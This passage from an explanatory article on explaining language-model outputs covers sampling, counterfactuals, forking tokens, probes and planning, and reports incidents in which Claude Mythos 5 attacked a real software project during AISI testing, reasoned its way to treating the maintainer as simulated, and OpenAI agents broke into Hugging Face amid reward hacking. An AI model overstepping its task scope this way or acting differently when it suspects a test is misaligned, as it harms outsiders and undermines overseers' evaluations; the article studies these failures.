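The engineer also has to decide what counts as the same output. The exact wording of a long reply will almost never recur, so the engineer has to count a type of reply, and the rate depends on the type chosen. The system might deny the claim in 15% of its replies, but both deny it and accuse the customer of lying in only 1%.

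The rate at which a system produces an output affects what needs explaining, although it doesn't explain anything by itself. If the system denies the claim 95% of the time, something about the claim or the training presumably makes it do so, whereas if it denies the claim 2% of the time, the customer mostly had bad luck.

### What made it likely?

To find out what affects the rate, the engineer can change one thing and rerun the model. Suppose the customer mentioned that she had asked for a refund before, and the system denies the claim in 8 of 20 reruns with that sentence and in 3 of 20 without it. Chance could plausibly explain the difference, because if the 11 denials had fallen at random between the two sets of reruns, a gap at least that wide would turn up about 16% of the time. If the system denied the claim in 40 of 100 reruns with the sentence and 15 of 100 without it, chance would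 be a very poor explanation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used this method to investigate a serious incident. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

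The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have attacked because it took them for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. A long task can involve more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the attack and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the live internet.

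Mythos 5 ran 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In another set of runs, the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack.

| What the summary contained | Runs in which Mythos 5 continued the attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 | 86% to 100% |
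| All 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 | 3% to 31% |

"Continued" here includes preparing for another attack as well as attempting one. The instruction greatly changed what the model did. The clarifications had no visible effect on its actions, but they did change its answers to direct questions. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. This makes it hard to explain the attack as an honest mistake about who the maintainer was.

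The researchers tested the instruction only together with the clarifications, so we don't know whether it would have worked without them. Three attacks in 25 runs is also a lot for a model that has just read an instruction not to attack.

The researchers also tried changing the model. Across the ten models they ran this way, 42% of replays continued the attack, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Swapping models changes many things at once, though, and Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from Opus 5.5 suspecting more often that it was being tested.

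All of these replays concern a single situation. To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model working on a security challenge might attack an outsider. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of an attack in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

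### What if the random numbers had been the same?

The customer may not be satisfied with a comparison of rates. She wants to know whether *she* would have got her money if she hadn't mentioned the earlier refund. That is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened on this occasion if something had been different. One way to answer it is to change the prompt and run the model again with the same random numbers.

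Beckers's *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* discusses two methods from 2025, one by Chatzi and colleagues and the other by Ravfogel and colleagues, for working out what a model would have replied to a different prompt. Both use the Gumbel sampler, which adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. To get the counterfactual reply, you keep the same random amounts but use the scores for the new prompt.

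Suppose the scores of "can't" and "can" for the borderline request would have been the other way round if the user had given a good reason for it.

| Token | Random amount | Score without the reason | Total | Score with the reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 0.2 | 2 | **2.2** | 1 | 1.2 |
| can | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | **2.5** |
| might | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The original reply was "can't", and with the reason it would have been "can". On this method, then, the missing reason made the difference.

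The method is attractive because it has a property called counterfactual stability. The reply can switch to another token only if the new prompt multiplies that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. If the original reply had been "can", for example, it would have to stay the same, because giving the reason makes "can" 2.7 times as likely and makes no other token more likely. If you instead ran the new prompt with fresh random numbers, you would get "can't" about a quarter of the time, and it might look as though a good reason had made the model switch from helping to refusing.

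But the answer depends on how the sampler works, even when the probabilities stay the same. The more familiar sampler lays the tokens along a line from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for two orders of the tokens when the random number is 0.30.

| Order on the line | Reply without the reason | Reply with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| can't, can, might | "can't" (0 to 0.665) | "can" (0.245 to 0.910) |
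| might, can't, can | "can't" (0.090 to 0.755) | "can't" (0.090 to 0.335) |

Both samplers give every token the same probability as before, both received the number 0.30, and both refused. The reason would have changed the refusal into help with the first sampler, but would have changed nothing with the second. The samplers differ only in the order of the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with the request.

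Often nobody has recorded the random number. In that case, you can average over all the numbers that would have produced the original "can't", but the result still varies with the sampler. The last row gives the probabilities for a fresh run, which don't depend on the original reply.

| Method | "can't" | "can" | "might" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, in the order can't, can, might | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0 |
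| Line, in the order can't, might, can | 0.368 | 0.497 | 0.135 |
| Gumbel sampler | 0.368 | 0.592 | 0.040 |
| Fresh run with the new prompt | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

Beckers argues for the last row. He objects to the Gumbel methods because they represent a nondeterministic model as a deterministic one with hidden inputs. They also assume that you can replace a model's sampler and still have the same model.

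A literal description of the computer would be deterministic too, but it would have to include the real random number generator. If the generator took its seed from the clock, the question "What would the reply have been with a different prompt?" could have different answers on different days, which is irrelevant to someone asking about the prompt. Beckers prefers to treat the draw as truly random, as the designers intended. One draw then carries no information about how another would have turned out, so the counterfactual probabilities are the model's ordinary probabilities for the new prompt.

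In one of Beckers's examples, a model has a thousand equally likely outcomes, whichever of two inputs it gets. Suppose the outcome was 1. Counterfactual stability implies that it would certainly have been 1 with the other input too, whereas Beckers holds that it could have been any of the thousand.

The Gumbel sampler also changes probabilities in ways that stability doesn't require. In an example that Beckers takes from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, the new input leaves two possible outcomes with ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Stability rules out neither of them, but the Gumbel method changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, and nothing in the original result justifies the shift.

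This seems a strong objection to treating the Gumbel answer as the single correct answer. Fixed random numbers are still useful, though. Beckers himself mentions that they let researchers compare several models with fewer samples. And an engineer who has the real sampler and the seed can run the new prompt with the old seed to see what that program would have produced. But telling the customer that she was refused the refund because of her wording would be misleading if a different ordering of the vocabulary would have reversed the verdict. In a long reply, the comparison also soon stops being informative, because after the first changed token the old random numbers apply to different distributions.

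Beckers's method works even with commercial models whose samplers are secret. An engineer who uses it is again comparing rates. The customer learns that her chance of a denial would have been 15% instead of 40% without the sentence about the earlier refund, and probably no one can honestly tell her more than that.

### Where did the outcome turn?

A reply of several hundred tokens involves several hundred draws, and most of them don't affect the outcome. To find the ones that do, the engineer can cut the reply off after each token, run the model many times from each cut and record how often the completed reply ends in a denial. A token at which this rate changes sharply is a forking token.

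In the borderline request, suppose that 98% of replies beginning "I can't" end in a refusal, along with 5% of those beginning "I can" and 40% of those beginning "I might". Before the model draws that word, the chance of a refusal is

$$0.665 \times 0.98 + 0.245 \times 0.05 + 0.090 \times 0.40 = 0.70$$

If the draw gives "can", the chance of a refusal falls from 70% to 5% in a single step. In general, the rate at any point is the average of the rates after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

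$$v(s) = \sum_i p_i \, v(s + i)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $s + i$ is the same text with token $i$ added, and $v$ is the chance of a refusal from that point. Any change in $v$ therefore comes from which token is drawn. In a reply that began "I can" and went on to help, the chance of a refusal fell from 70% to zero, and the word "can" accounted for 65 of those 70 percentage points.

A token can be hard to predict without being a fork in this sense. For example, whether the model samples "big" or "large" changes the wording but not the outcome.

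The method takes a lot of computation. Cutting a 500-token reply after every token and rerunning the model 100 times from each cut requires 50,000 continuations. Cutting after each sentence requires fewer, and for a model that reasons first, the sentences of its reasoning are natural places to cut. Reducing the number of reruns per cut is riskier. With only 20 from each cut, a jump from 15% to 40% could easily be noise, and in a long text some such jumps will occur by chance.

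*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of AISI's 43 original runs. Anthropic replayed the July incident by restarting the model from a particular point in the transcript. The model began the attack on the software project in 83% of these replays, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

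The rate of 9 in 43 covers unsanctioned actions of every kind, so the rate of this particular attack was no higher. Something in the text before the chosen point had therefore probably made the attack much more likely than it was at the start. To find out what, someone would have to replay the transcript from earlier points as well. The text can't be the whole explanation, because the other models mostly didn't attack when they continued from the same point.

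AISI's replays began when Mythos 5 was already pursuing the maintainer's project, so the 25 attacks in 25 runs show how hard the model was to stop, but not how likely it was to pursue the project in the first place.

### What does the model answer when asked?

The easiest method is to ask the model why it wrote what it did. The model can read the transcript, but the transcript doesn't include the random numbers used in sampling. If the refund system had a 2% chance of denying the claim and denied it, the model can't see the number that led to the denial, but it will probably give a reason anyway. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, the models' explanations supported whichever number sampling had selected.

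We can check such explanations because they imply predictions. If the system's explanation for denying the claim is that the receipt was missing, adding a receipt should lower the rate of denials. Similarly, Beckers proposes asking a model how it would have answered a different prompt, then running that prompt and comparing the answers. He credits Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) with the first evaluation of models on counterfactual explanations of their own outputs, and reports that they found the models still rather poor at giving them. Their method is sound only for deterministic models. With sampling, a model would have to predict how often it would give each answer, and checking that takes many runs.

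AISI's investigation provides indirect evidence on the same question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was a real person, Mythos 5 often answered no and gave reasons. They judged 15 kinds of reason clearly invalid. In 90% of its responses, the model cited a file showing that the project used Claude, although many human programmers use Claude. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the actual year. Every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

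The attack doesn't seem to have depended on these reasons. The researchers based some of their 16 clarifications on them, for instance by removing details that Mythos 5 had cited, and the model still continued the attack in every run. They also questioned it after each turn of those runs, and the longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Yet when Claude Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen along the way, it judged that in 18 of the 25 runs the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test.

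Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach conclusions that would let it finish its task. That fits the results well, though the researchers lack the information about training needed to confirm the cause. A false conclusion, once the model had reached it, may also have helped to keep the attack going. The researchers asked about the maintainer rather than the model's reasons for acting, so this is not a direct test of self-explanation.

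The results also depended on which question the models were asked. Six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behaviour.

The reasoning that a model writes while it works can leave out what matters, even if it seems a better guide than the model's answers afterwards. Among the replays in which models attacked, 11% to 57% contained any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model.

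A model's stated reasons can still be useful as hypotheses. In the 100 scenarios, when Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5's mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. If those reasons are genuine, removing the obstacles should increase Mythos 5's attacks much more than Opus 5's. Researchers could test this by running both models again in scenarios with fewer obstacles.

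### Matching the method to the question

The customer's "why?" could be any of the questions in this table. The answers are invented.

| What she wants to know | Method | The sort of answer she would get |
|---|---|---|
| Does this happen a lot? | Rerun the same text | The system denies this claim about 40% of the time |
| Why was a denial that likely? | Change one factor and compare rates | Without the sentence about an earlier refund, the rate is 15% |
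| Would my claim have succeeded without that sentence? | Keep the random numbers and change the prompt | Yes, but only given this particular sampler |
| At what point did it go wrong? | Rerun from each point in the reply | When the system wrote that the parcel had arrived on time |
| What reason does the system give? | Ask it | The receipt was missing, which someone still has to check |

She might also ask why the system denied the claim *rather than* paying it. On Hitchcock's account of chance explanation, the sentence about the earlier refund answers this because it changed the odds of denial. Sober would reject that answer because the chance of denial was still only 40%, so the system was more likely to pay.

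## What is settled before the word is drawn

If the refund system denies a claim in 99% of reruns, the outcome was almost settled before the system wrote a word. The statement "It decided to deny the claim" can then refer to more than the random number used to pick the words.

But an outcome can be settled without anyone deciding it. A thermostat in a cold room is certain to turn on the heating. To decide in the middle sense, as a chess program does, a system has to represent several options, compare them, and carry one forward so that it affects the output.

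For a language model, each part needs its own evidence. Researchers can look for an option in the network's activity, then alter that activity and see whether the output changes. Comparison is harder to show, because they would have to find something like a rating for each option and show that changing the ratings changes which option wins.

### The secret number

Suppose you ask a chatbot to choose a number between 1 and 10, keep it secret and reply only "DONE". It replies "DONE", and when you ask for the number a few turns later, it answers "7". You would naturally conclude that it picked 7 at the start and remembered it.

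Shkolnikov explains why this doesn't follow. Apart from rounding noise, the network's state depends only on the text so far, which in every run is your request and the word "DONE". Its stored intermediate results come from that text too, so they can't hold a number that differs between runs. Yet if you rerun the model from the final question, it may answer 7 one time and 3 the next. The runs first differ at the draw that produces the number, so nothing before that draw can have selected 7 in one run and 3 in the other.

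In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues used the game of twenty questions to illustrate that a chatbot can claim to have thought of an object without having settled on one. Its answers only have to be consistent with each other, and each one rules out more objects. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits its answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well.

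Shkolnikov tested the argument on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using a list of ten numbered options. When he only told the models to choose an option secretly, their later answers were spread across the ten. But both models could keep to a secret choice if the text contained one. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. When he asked for the value listed beside the option instead of its number, both models got it right in all 160 cases.

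Luo and colleagues asked models about their secret at several points in a game. The answers changed, which they interpreted as drift in the models' beliefs. In the same comparison, Shkolnikov found similar drift when no secret existed and almost none when the instructions supplied one.

The underlying error, which he calls *deferred commitment*, is to take a model's later report of a choice as proof that the model had already made it. The error also applies to reasons. When the instructions said that the model had chosen option 8 because it was even, the model later gave that reason. But the models also gave reasons for options that a draw had selected.

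The argument rules out a choice that belongs to one run, but not a preference that every run shares. GPT-4o, for example, favours 7 when asked for a random digit, even in runs where it gives a different one. If a model answered 7 in every run, we could fairly say that the outcome was settled before the draw. It might still not have been settled at "DONE", because the question about the number adds new text that could help produce the answer.

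The argument also depends on the text being identical. A reasoning model might write "I'll take 7" in reasoning hidden from the user, then reply "DONE". If the software keeps that reasoning for later turns, the model did pick 7 earlier and can report it.

### Planning a rhyme

Poems are a good place to look for something settled early, because a rhyming line is easier to write if you know its last word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

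The researchers broke the network's activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed both and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line on that word 70% of the time. The model also wrote the rest of the line to fit. For instance, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the line that ended in "green" was about a meadow.

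This is the best evidence so far for a decision in the middle sense, because the network represented two candidate words and one of them shaped the line. It is less clear that anything in the network compared them. The researchers traced how the sound of "grab it" activated both words, but one word can end up in the line because it is more strongly associated with carrots, without anything rating the two as endings. They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

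In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) proposed a stricter definition of planning. The network must represent a future word, and that representation must cause it both to produce the word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Being able to predict the word from the network's activity isn't enough, because a model that could only count 0, 2, 4, 6 would be easy to predict many steps ahead even though it wasn't planning.

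Their simplest test asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model must already be planning to write "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internal activity they studied, the largest, with 14 billion weights, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Where a model succeeded, switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Where it failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not. The planned word therefore affected which article the model wrote. But no other word was a serious candidate in this sentence, so the test shows a model planning a word, not selecting one from several.

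The same models did little planning in verse. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete 985 rhyming couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyming word before reaching the end of the line, but that word seldom affected the words leading up to it.

Other attempts to repeat Anthropic's finding in open models have had mixed results. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger models, but altering that activity showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, added a feature for a rhyme word at the line break in four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. That word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. Jacopin then replaced all of the network's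 activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger, Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the finding applies, not a refutation. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports that adding a signal for a different rhyme can change the rhyme in many open models. These results may be compatible, because adding a strong signal shows that a model *can* use advance information about the rhyme, while swapping in activity from another poem tests whether it normally does.

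*What's the plan?* also tests whether a line leads up to its last word. In one example, a model has written "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers remove the first line of the couplet and the word "trick", then have the model complete the line again. If it supplies "trick" more often than it would after other lines, the earlier words must have been leading up to it.

### Answers that hardly vary

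If a model gives the same answer every time despite random sampling, the draw did little to determine that answer. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, looked for such answers at temperature 1. They gave six models the number of heads in ten coin tosses and asked for the number to expect in a hundred. If a model was given 7 and predicted 70, for example, a program simulated ten tosses of a coin with a 70% chance of heads and gave the model the new count, repeating the process for many rounds.

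A model that always predicts in proportion will eventually reach ten heads or none and stay there. Starting from seven heads, it should reach all heads in 70% of chains. A model that bases its predictions on its own expectations about coins should end up with the same spread of results wherever it starts.

GPT-4o mini fitted the first pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B fitted the second, with the two Claude models centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 2B fell between the two. On a similar task about life expectancy, all six models fitted the second pattern, so GPT-4o mini was near-deterministic only on the coin task.

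Cui and Yu conclude that some models make near-deterministic decisions and others make random ones, but their test can't reliably distinguish the two. A model whose predictions varied evenly between 65 and 75 after seven heads would also end on all heads 70% of the time, as long as it always predicted 0 after no heads and 100 after ten. And a model that *always* predicted 60 after seven heads, because it expects coins to be fair, would look random, since the simulated tosses would erase the effect of its starting point. The test detects whether prior expectations influence the answer.

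Asking the same question repeatedly is a more direct test. Foster in effect did this when he asked Gemma and Qwen to randomise. With reasoning on, they always picked the likelier letter, so those answers were settled before the final draw. But stability alone does not show how a model reached its answer. A calculator also gives the same answer every time, and predicting 70 heads after seven in ten may be closer to arithmetic than to choosing. Cui and Yu did not examine or alter the models' internals.

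### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If researchers can tell what a model will answer before its written reasoning starts, the reasoning may only be dressing up something already settled.

Researchers use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict an outcome from the network's internal activity at one point in the text. They usually measure its accuracy as AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random example of one outcome (a refusal, say) than to a random example of the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

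Three studies took readings from a model at or just before the start of its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sport. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model would use a tool, such as a weather service. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied whether a model would refuse a request.

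| What the probe predicted | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | Five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models | 0.81 to 1.00 on three kinds of question, 0.69 to 0.88 on logic |
| Use a tool or not | Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B | Above 0.90 |
| Refuse or comply | Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B | 0.84 to 0.95 |

Even a probe with figures as impressive as these can pick up information that the network never uses. Two of the teams therefore *steered* the models. They calculated the average difference in the network's activity between the two outcomes, then added that difference to the activity to push the model towards one outcome or the other.

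Esakkiraja and colleagues' strongest push changed 11% to 79% of choices when the models reasoned first, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. A push taken from an unrelated task changed none. In one case, a user typed "play baby Shark" when the model's only tool was a volume control. Without the push, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play songs. After the push, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

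Cox and colleagues also changed their models' answers more often by pushing towards a particular answer than by pushing equally hard in random directions. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the conclusion didn't follow from it.

But both teams kept steering the model while it wrote, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from steering the answer directly. So the experiments show that this kind of activity influences the answer, but they don't show that the activity present before the reasoning had already settled it. Steering also had little success on the only model Cox and colleagues tested that was trained specifically to reason.

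Another of their experiments suggests that a model's answer can be readable early and still change. They gave models reasoning with a mistake that led to the opposite answer. On questions about anachronisms, where the probes had been almost perfect, this changed more than half of every model's answers. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. These models seem to have had a preferred answer that they mostly didn't need the reasoning to reach, but would drop it when the reasoning supported the opposite one.

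Ri and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affected refusals by cutting it off early. They had each model write eight final replies after the first fifth of its reasoning, and scored how much the replies disagreed, from 0 if all eight went the same way to 1 if they split evenly. Seven refusals and one compliance would score 0.44, and every model averaged below 0.2. The reasoning often appeared to change direction, with a sentence in favour of helping after several against. But about 74% of these apparent changes came when at least 95% of the replies already went the same way.

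That is good evidence that the later reasoning had little effect, but weaker evidence about what was settled before sampling began. All eight replies shared the same first fifth, which the model had sampled, and a different opening might have led to a different outcome. Comparing replies with and without reasoning is a more direct test. Turning on reasoning changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of requests, and it never clearly reduced both kinds of mistake, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

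### What a probe cannot predict

These results are consistent with the secret number game, in which nothing had been settled beforehand. A probe that reads the network before the first draw reads a state that every rerun shares. It can predict that a model will probably refuse one request and comply with another. But if the model refuses a particular request in half of its reruns, no probe at that point can predict whether this run will end in refusal.

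High accuracy doesn't rule out such cases. Suppose a model refuses half of all requests with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. A probe that perfectly identifies which half a request belongs to will have an AUROC of 0.90, yet one reply in ten will go against its prediction because the draws overturned the usual outcome. The probe therefore detects something like a standing preference for each request, which is more than a die has but less than a choice made in this run.

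A probe may also be detecting the type of request rather than the coming response. Network activity that differs between a request for a bomb recipe and one for a bread recipe will predict refusals, even before the network's response is determined. Ri and colleagues checked that the first word of the reasoning didn't reveal the outcome, but this doesn't rule out cues in the request itself.

*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a better check, in a study of models that must either intervene or hold back. The researchers compared their probe with a predictor that used only the input text. When the model answered without reasoning, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 and the text predictor only 0.621, so the network had clearly computed more than could be predicted from the wording. When the same model reasoned first, its activity beforehand added little to what the text already provided, and its choice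 formed while it was writing.

### When the reasoning does the work

Whether the reasoning settles the answer seems to depend mostly on how hard the question is. Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on logic, where writing out the steps raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tracked each model's favoured answer to multiple-choice questions by probing the network's activity, by cutting off the reasoning and making the model answer at once, and by having another AI system try to identify the answer from the reasoning alone. On a test that mostly requires recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

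Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe predicted the answer with high confidence, though they did not steer the models. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. The skipped text would apparently have done little to settle the answers.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) use puzzles to demonstrate a separate problem with readings taken during the reasoning. While solving a puzzle, a model names several candidates, and just before it names one, the network must contain whatever it needs to write that name. A probe might therefore detect the next name rather than the final answer.

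They trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer, using readings taken just before the model first named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 97% of the time, compared with 23% by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, barely above the 19% expected by chance. They also swapped in the network's activity from just before a different candidate. This changed the next name to that candidate in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer to it in only 0.5%. The activity before a name therefore reflected the next word rather than a decision about the final answer.

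But the result reversed when Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was evidently detecting the answer the model would give rather than the right one. The researchers can't say which of the many differences between the two experiments caused the reversal, and their attempt to steer the final answer on the puzzles failed its own checks.

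### The missing comparison

Judged by the three parts of a decision in the middle sense, the findings look like this:

| Finding | Several options represented? | Compared? | One carried forward, with an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret number after "DONE" | No sign of it | No sign of it | Not in a single run |
| Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, such as "rabbit" and "habit" | Not shown | Yes |
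| "An" before "accountant" in Qwen-3 14B | Only one shown | Not shown | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini's coin predictions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yes-or-no answers and tool use | A contrast between two outcomes | Not shown | Partly, since steering works but continues into the answer |
| Refusals | A contrast between two outcomes | Not shown | Not tested by altering the network |
| Whether to intervene | A contrast between two outcomes | Not shown | Not shown |
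| Multiple-choice answers in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS | Plausibly, since the probe gives odds for all four | Perhaps, on hard questions | Partly, since stopping early costs little accuracy |
| Candidates in Qwen3.5-4B's puzzles | Yes, one after another | Not shown | The next name, but not the final answer |

The evidence throughout is weakest in its comparisons, and Boppana and colleagues come closest to finding a good one. They found that passages in which a model backtracks or suddenly realises something appeared almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a good deal. This suggests that such passages accompany real changes in which answer the network favours. But the evidence on whether the two happen at the same moment was inconsistent, so the passages may not cause the shifts.

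A better test would give a model two options whose merits the researchers can vary separately, such as two refund policies. They would look for activity that tracks how well each policy fits the claim, then raise one of these signals without changing the other. If the model switched policies when the raised signal overtook the other, it would be comparing them much as a chess program compares its ratings of two moves. The test could succeed even if the sampler sometimes drew the lower-rated policy, because the model would still have rated both policies before the draw.

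## What the words do to readers, and how to use them

Journalists can't wait for a test like that before they choose a verb. In August 2026, within days of the first technical reports on the Hugging Face break-in, people were arguing about whether anyone should write that OpenAI's agents had "wanted" to break in.

### The dispute over Patel's account

Most of the argument was about *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) that retells the incident "in plain English" as the story of three secret AI civilizations. He compares two of the agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He describes others as "giddy with excitement" when they find a message from another agent, and guesses that a few hours of failure felt to them like a week of banging their heads against a wall.

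The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026) reprints the core of his objection in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth says that agents don't experience time, feel excitement, die, assume things, want things or figure things out. In his view, they follow their code as water runs down a slope. He worries that language like Patel's distracts people from OpenAI's lax safeguards, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

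Other critics had narrower complaints, and *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) collects many of them. Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the White House on AI, recommended Patel's timeline but denied that the agents formed civilizations or had desires, any more than a processor thread does. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had objected to similar language the day before Patel's essay came out. She asked researchers to stay scientifically and philosophically rigorous, and to stop using words such as "suicide" for an agent's shutdown.

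Some critics objected mainly to how such language assigns blame. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who says it "points attention at the wrong problem". He thinks the real problem is that AI companies are in a race and have a strong incentive to neglect security. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) adds that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Olson prefers OpenAI's own explanation, which mentions extreme persistence on difficult tasks and "reward hacking", in which a system finds ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

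Patel defended his wording in an addendum. He wrote that he would happily call an alien species a civilization if it behaved like this, and that "collective" was the agents' own term. He saw no value in avoiding words for intention and motivation when nobody could make sense of the behaviour without them, an argument close to Goedecke's about prediction. Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism". He said that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. Similarly, an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon said that picturing "guys living in computers" would probably prepare people for the future better than the alternative.

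The writer Jon Stokes suggested that people's views follow their company's culture, with Google's staff treating AI as ordinary technology and Anthropic's treating it as human-like. Hurley points out that Kasirzadeh and Shevlin disagree even though both work at Google DeepMind. She found nothing that reliably predicts which side a researcher will take.

Seth's objection is much stronger against words that describe experiences, such as "giddy" and "felt", than against words that can describe what a system achieves, such as "discovered" and "figured out". An agent's excited messages are poor evidence of excitement, because a model trained on human writing would probably produce them whether or not it felt anything. But we can reasonably say that a chess program found a checkmate without implying that it enjoyed doing so.

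The comparison with water is also misleading, because a model, unlike water, can respond to written instructions. An instruction not to attack stopped Claude Mythos 5 in most of the UK AI Security Institute's replays. Saying that the agents did what their code told them is misleading too, since engineers wrote the code that runs the network, but no line of it specified an attack on Hugging Face.

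In September, the Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, said that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and that writers should avoid giving them human characteristics (Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a stylebook should make confident claims about metaphysics. Shevlin pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and that people often use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that a definition of "think" must be wrong if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics.

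The AP's list treats "feel" and "understand" alike, although a writer could have good reason to use one and not the other. "Decide" isn't on the list, but the AP's general advice seems to rule it out.

### How common is this language in the news?

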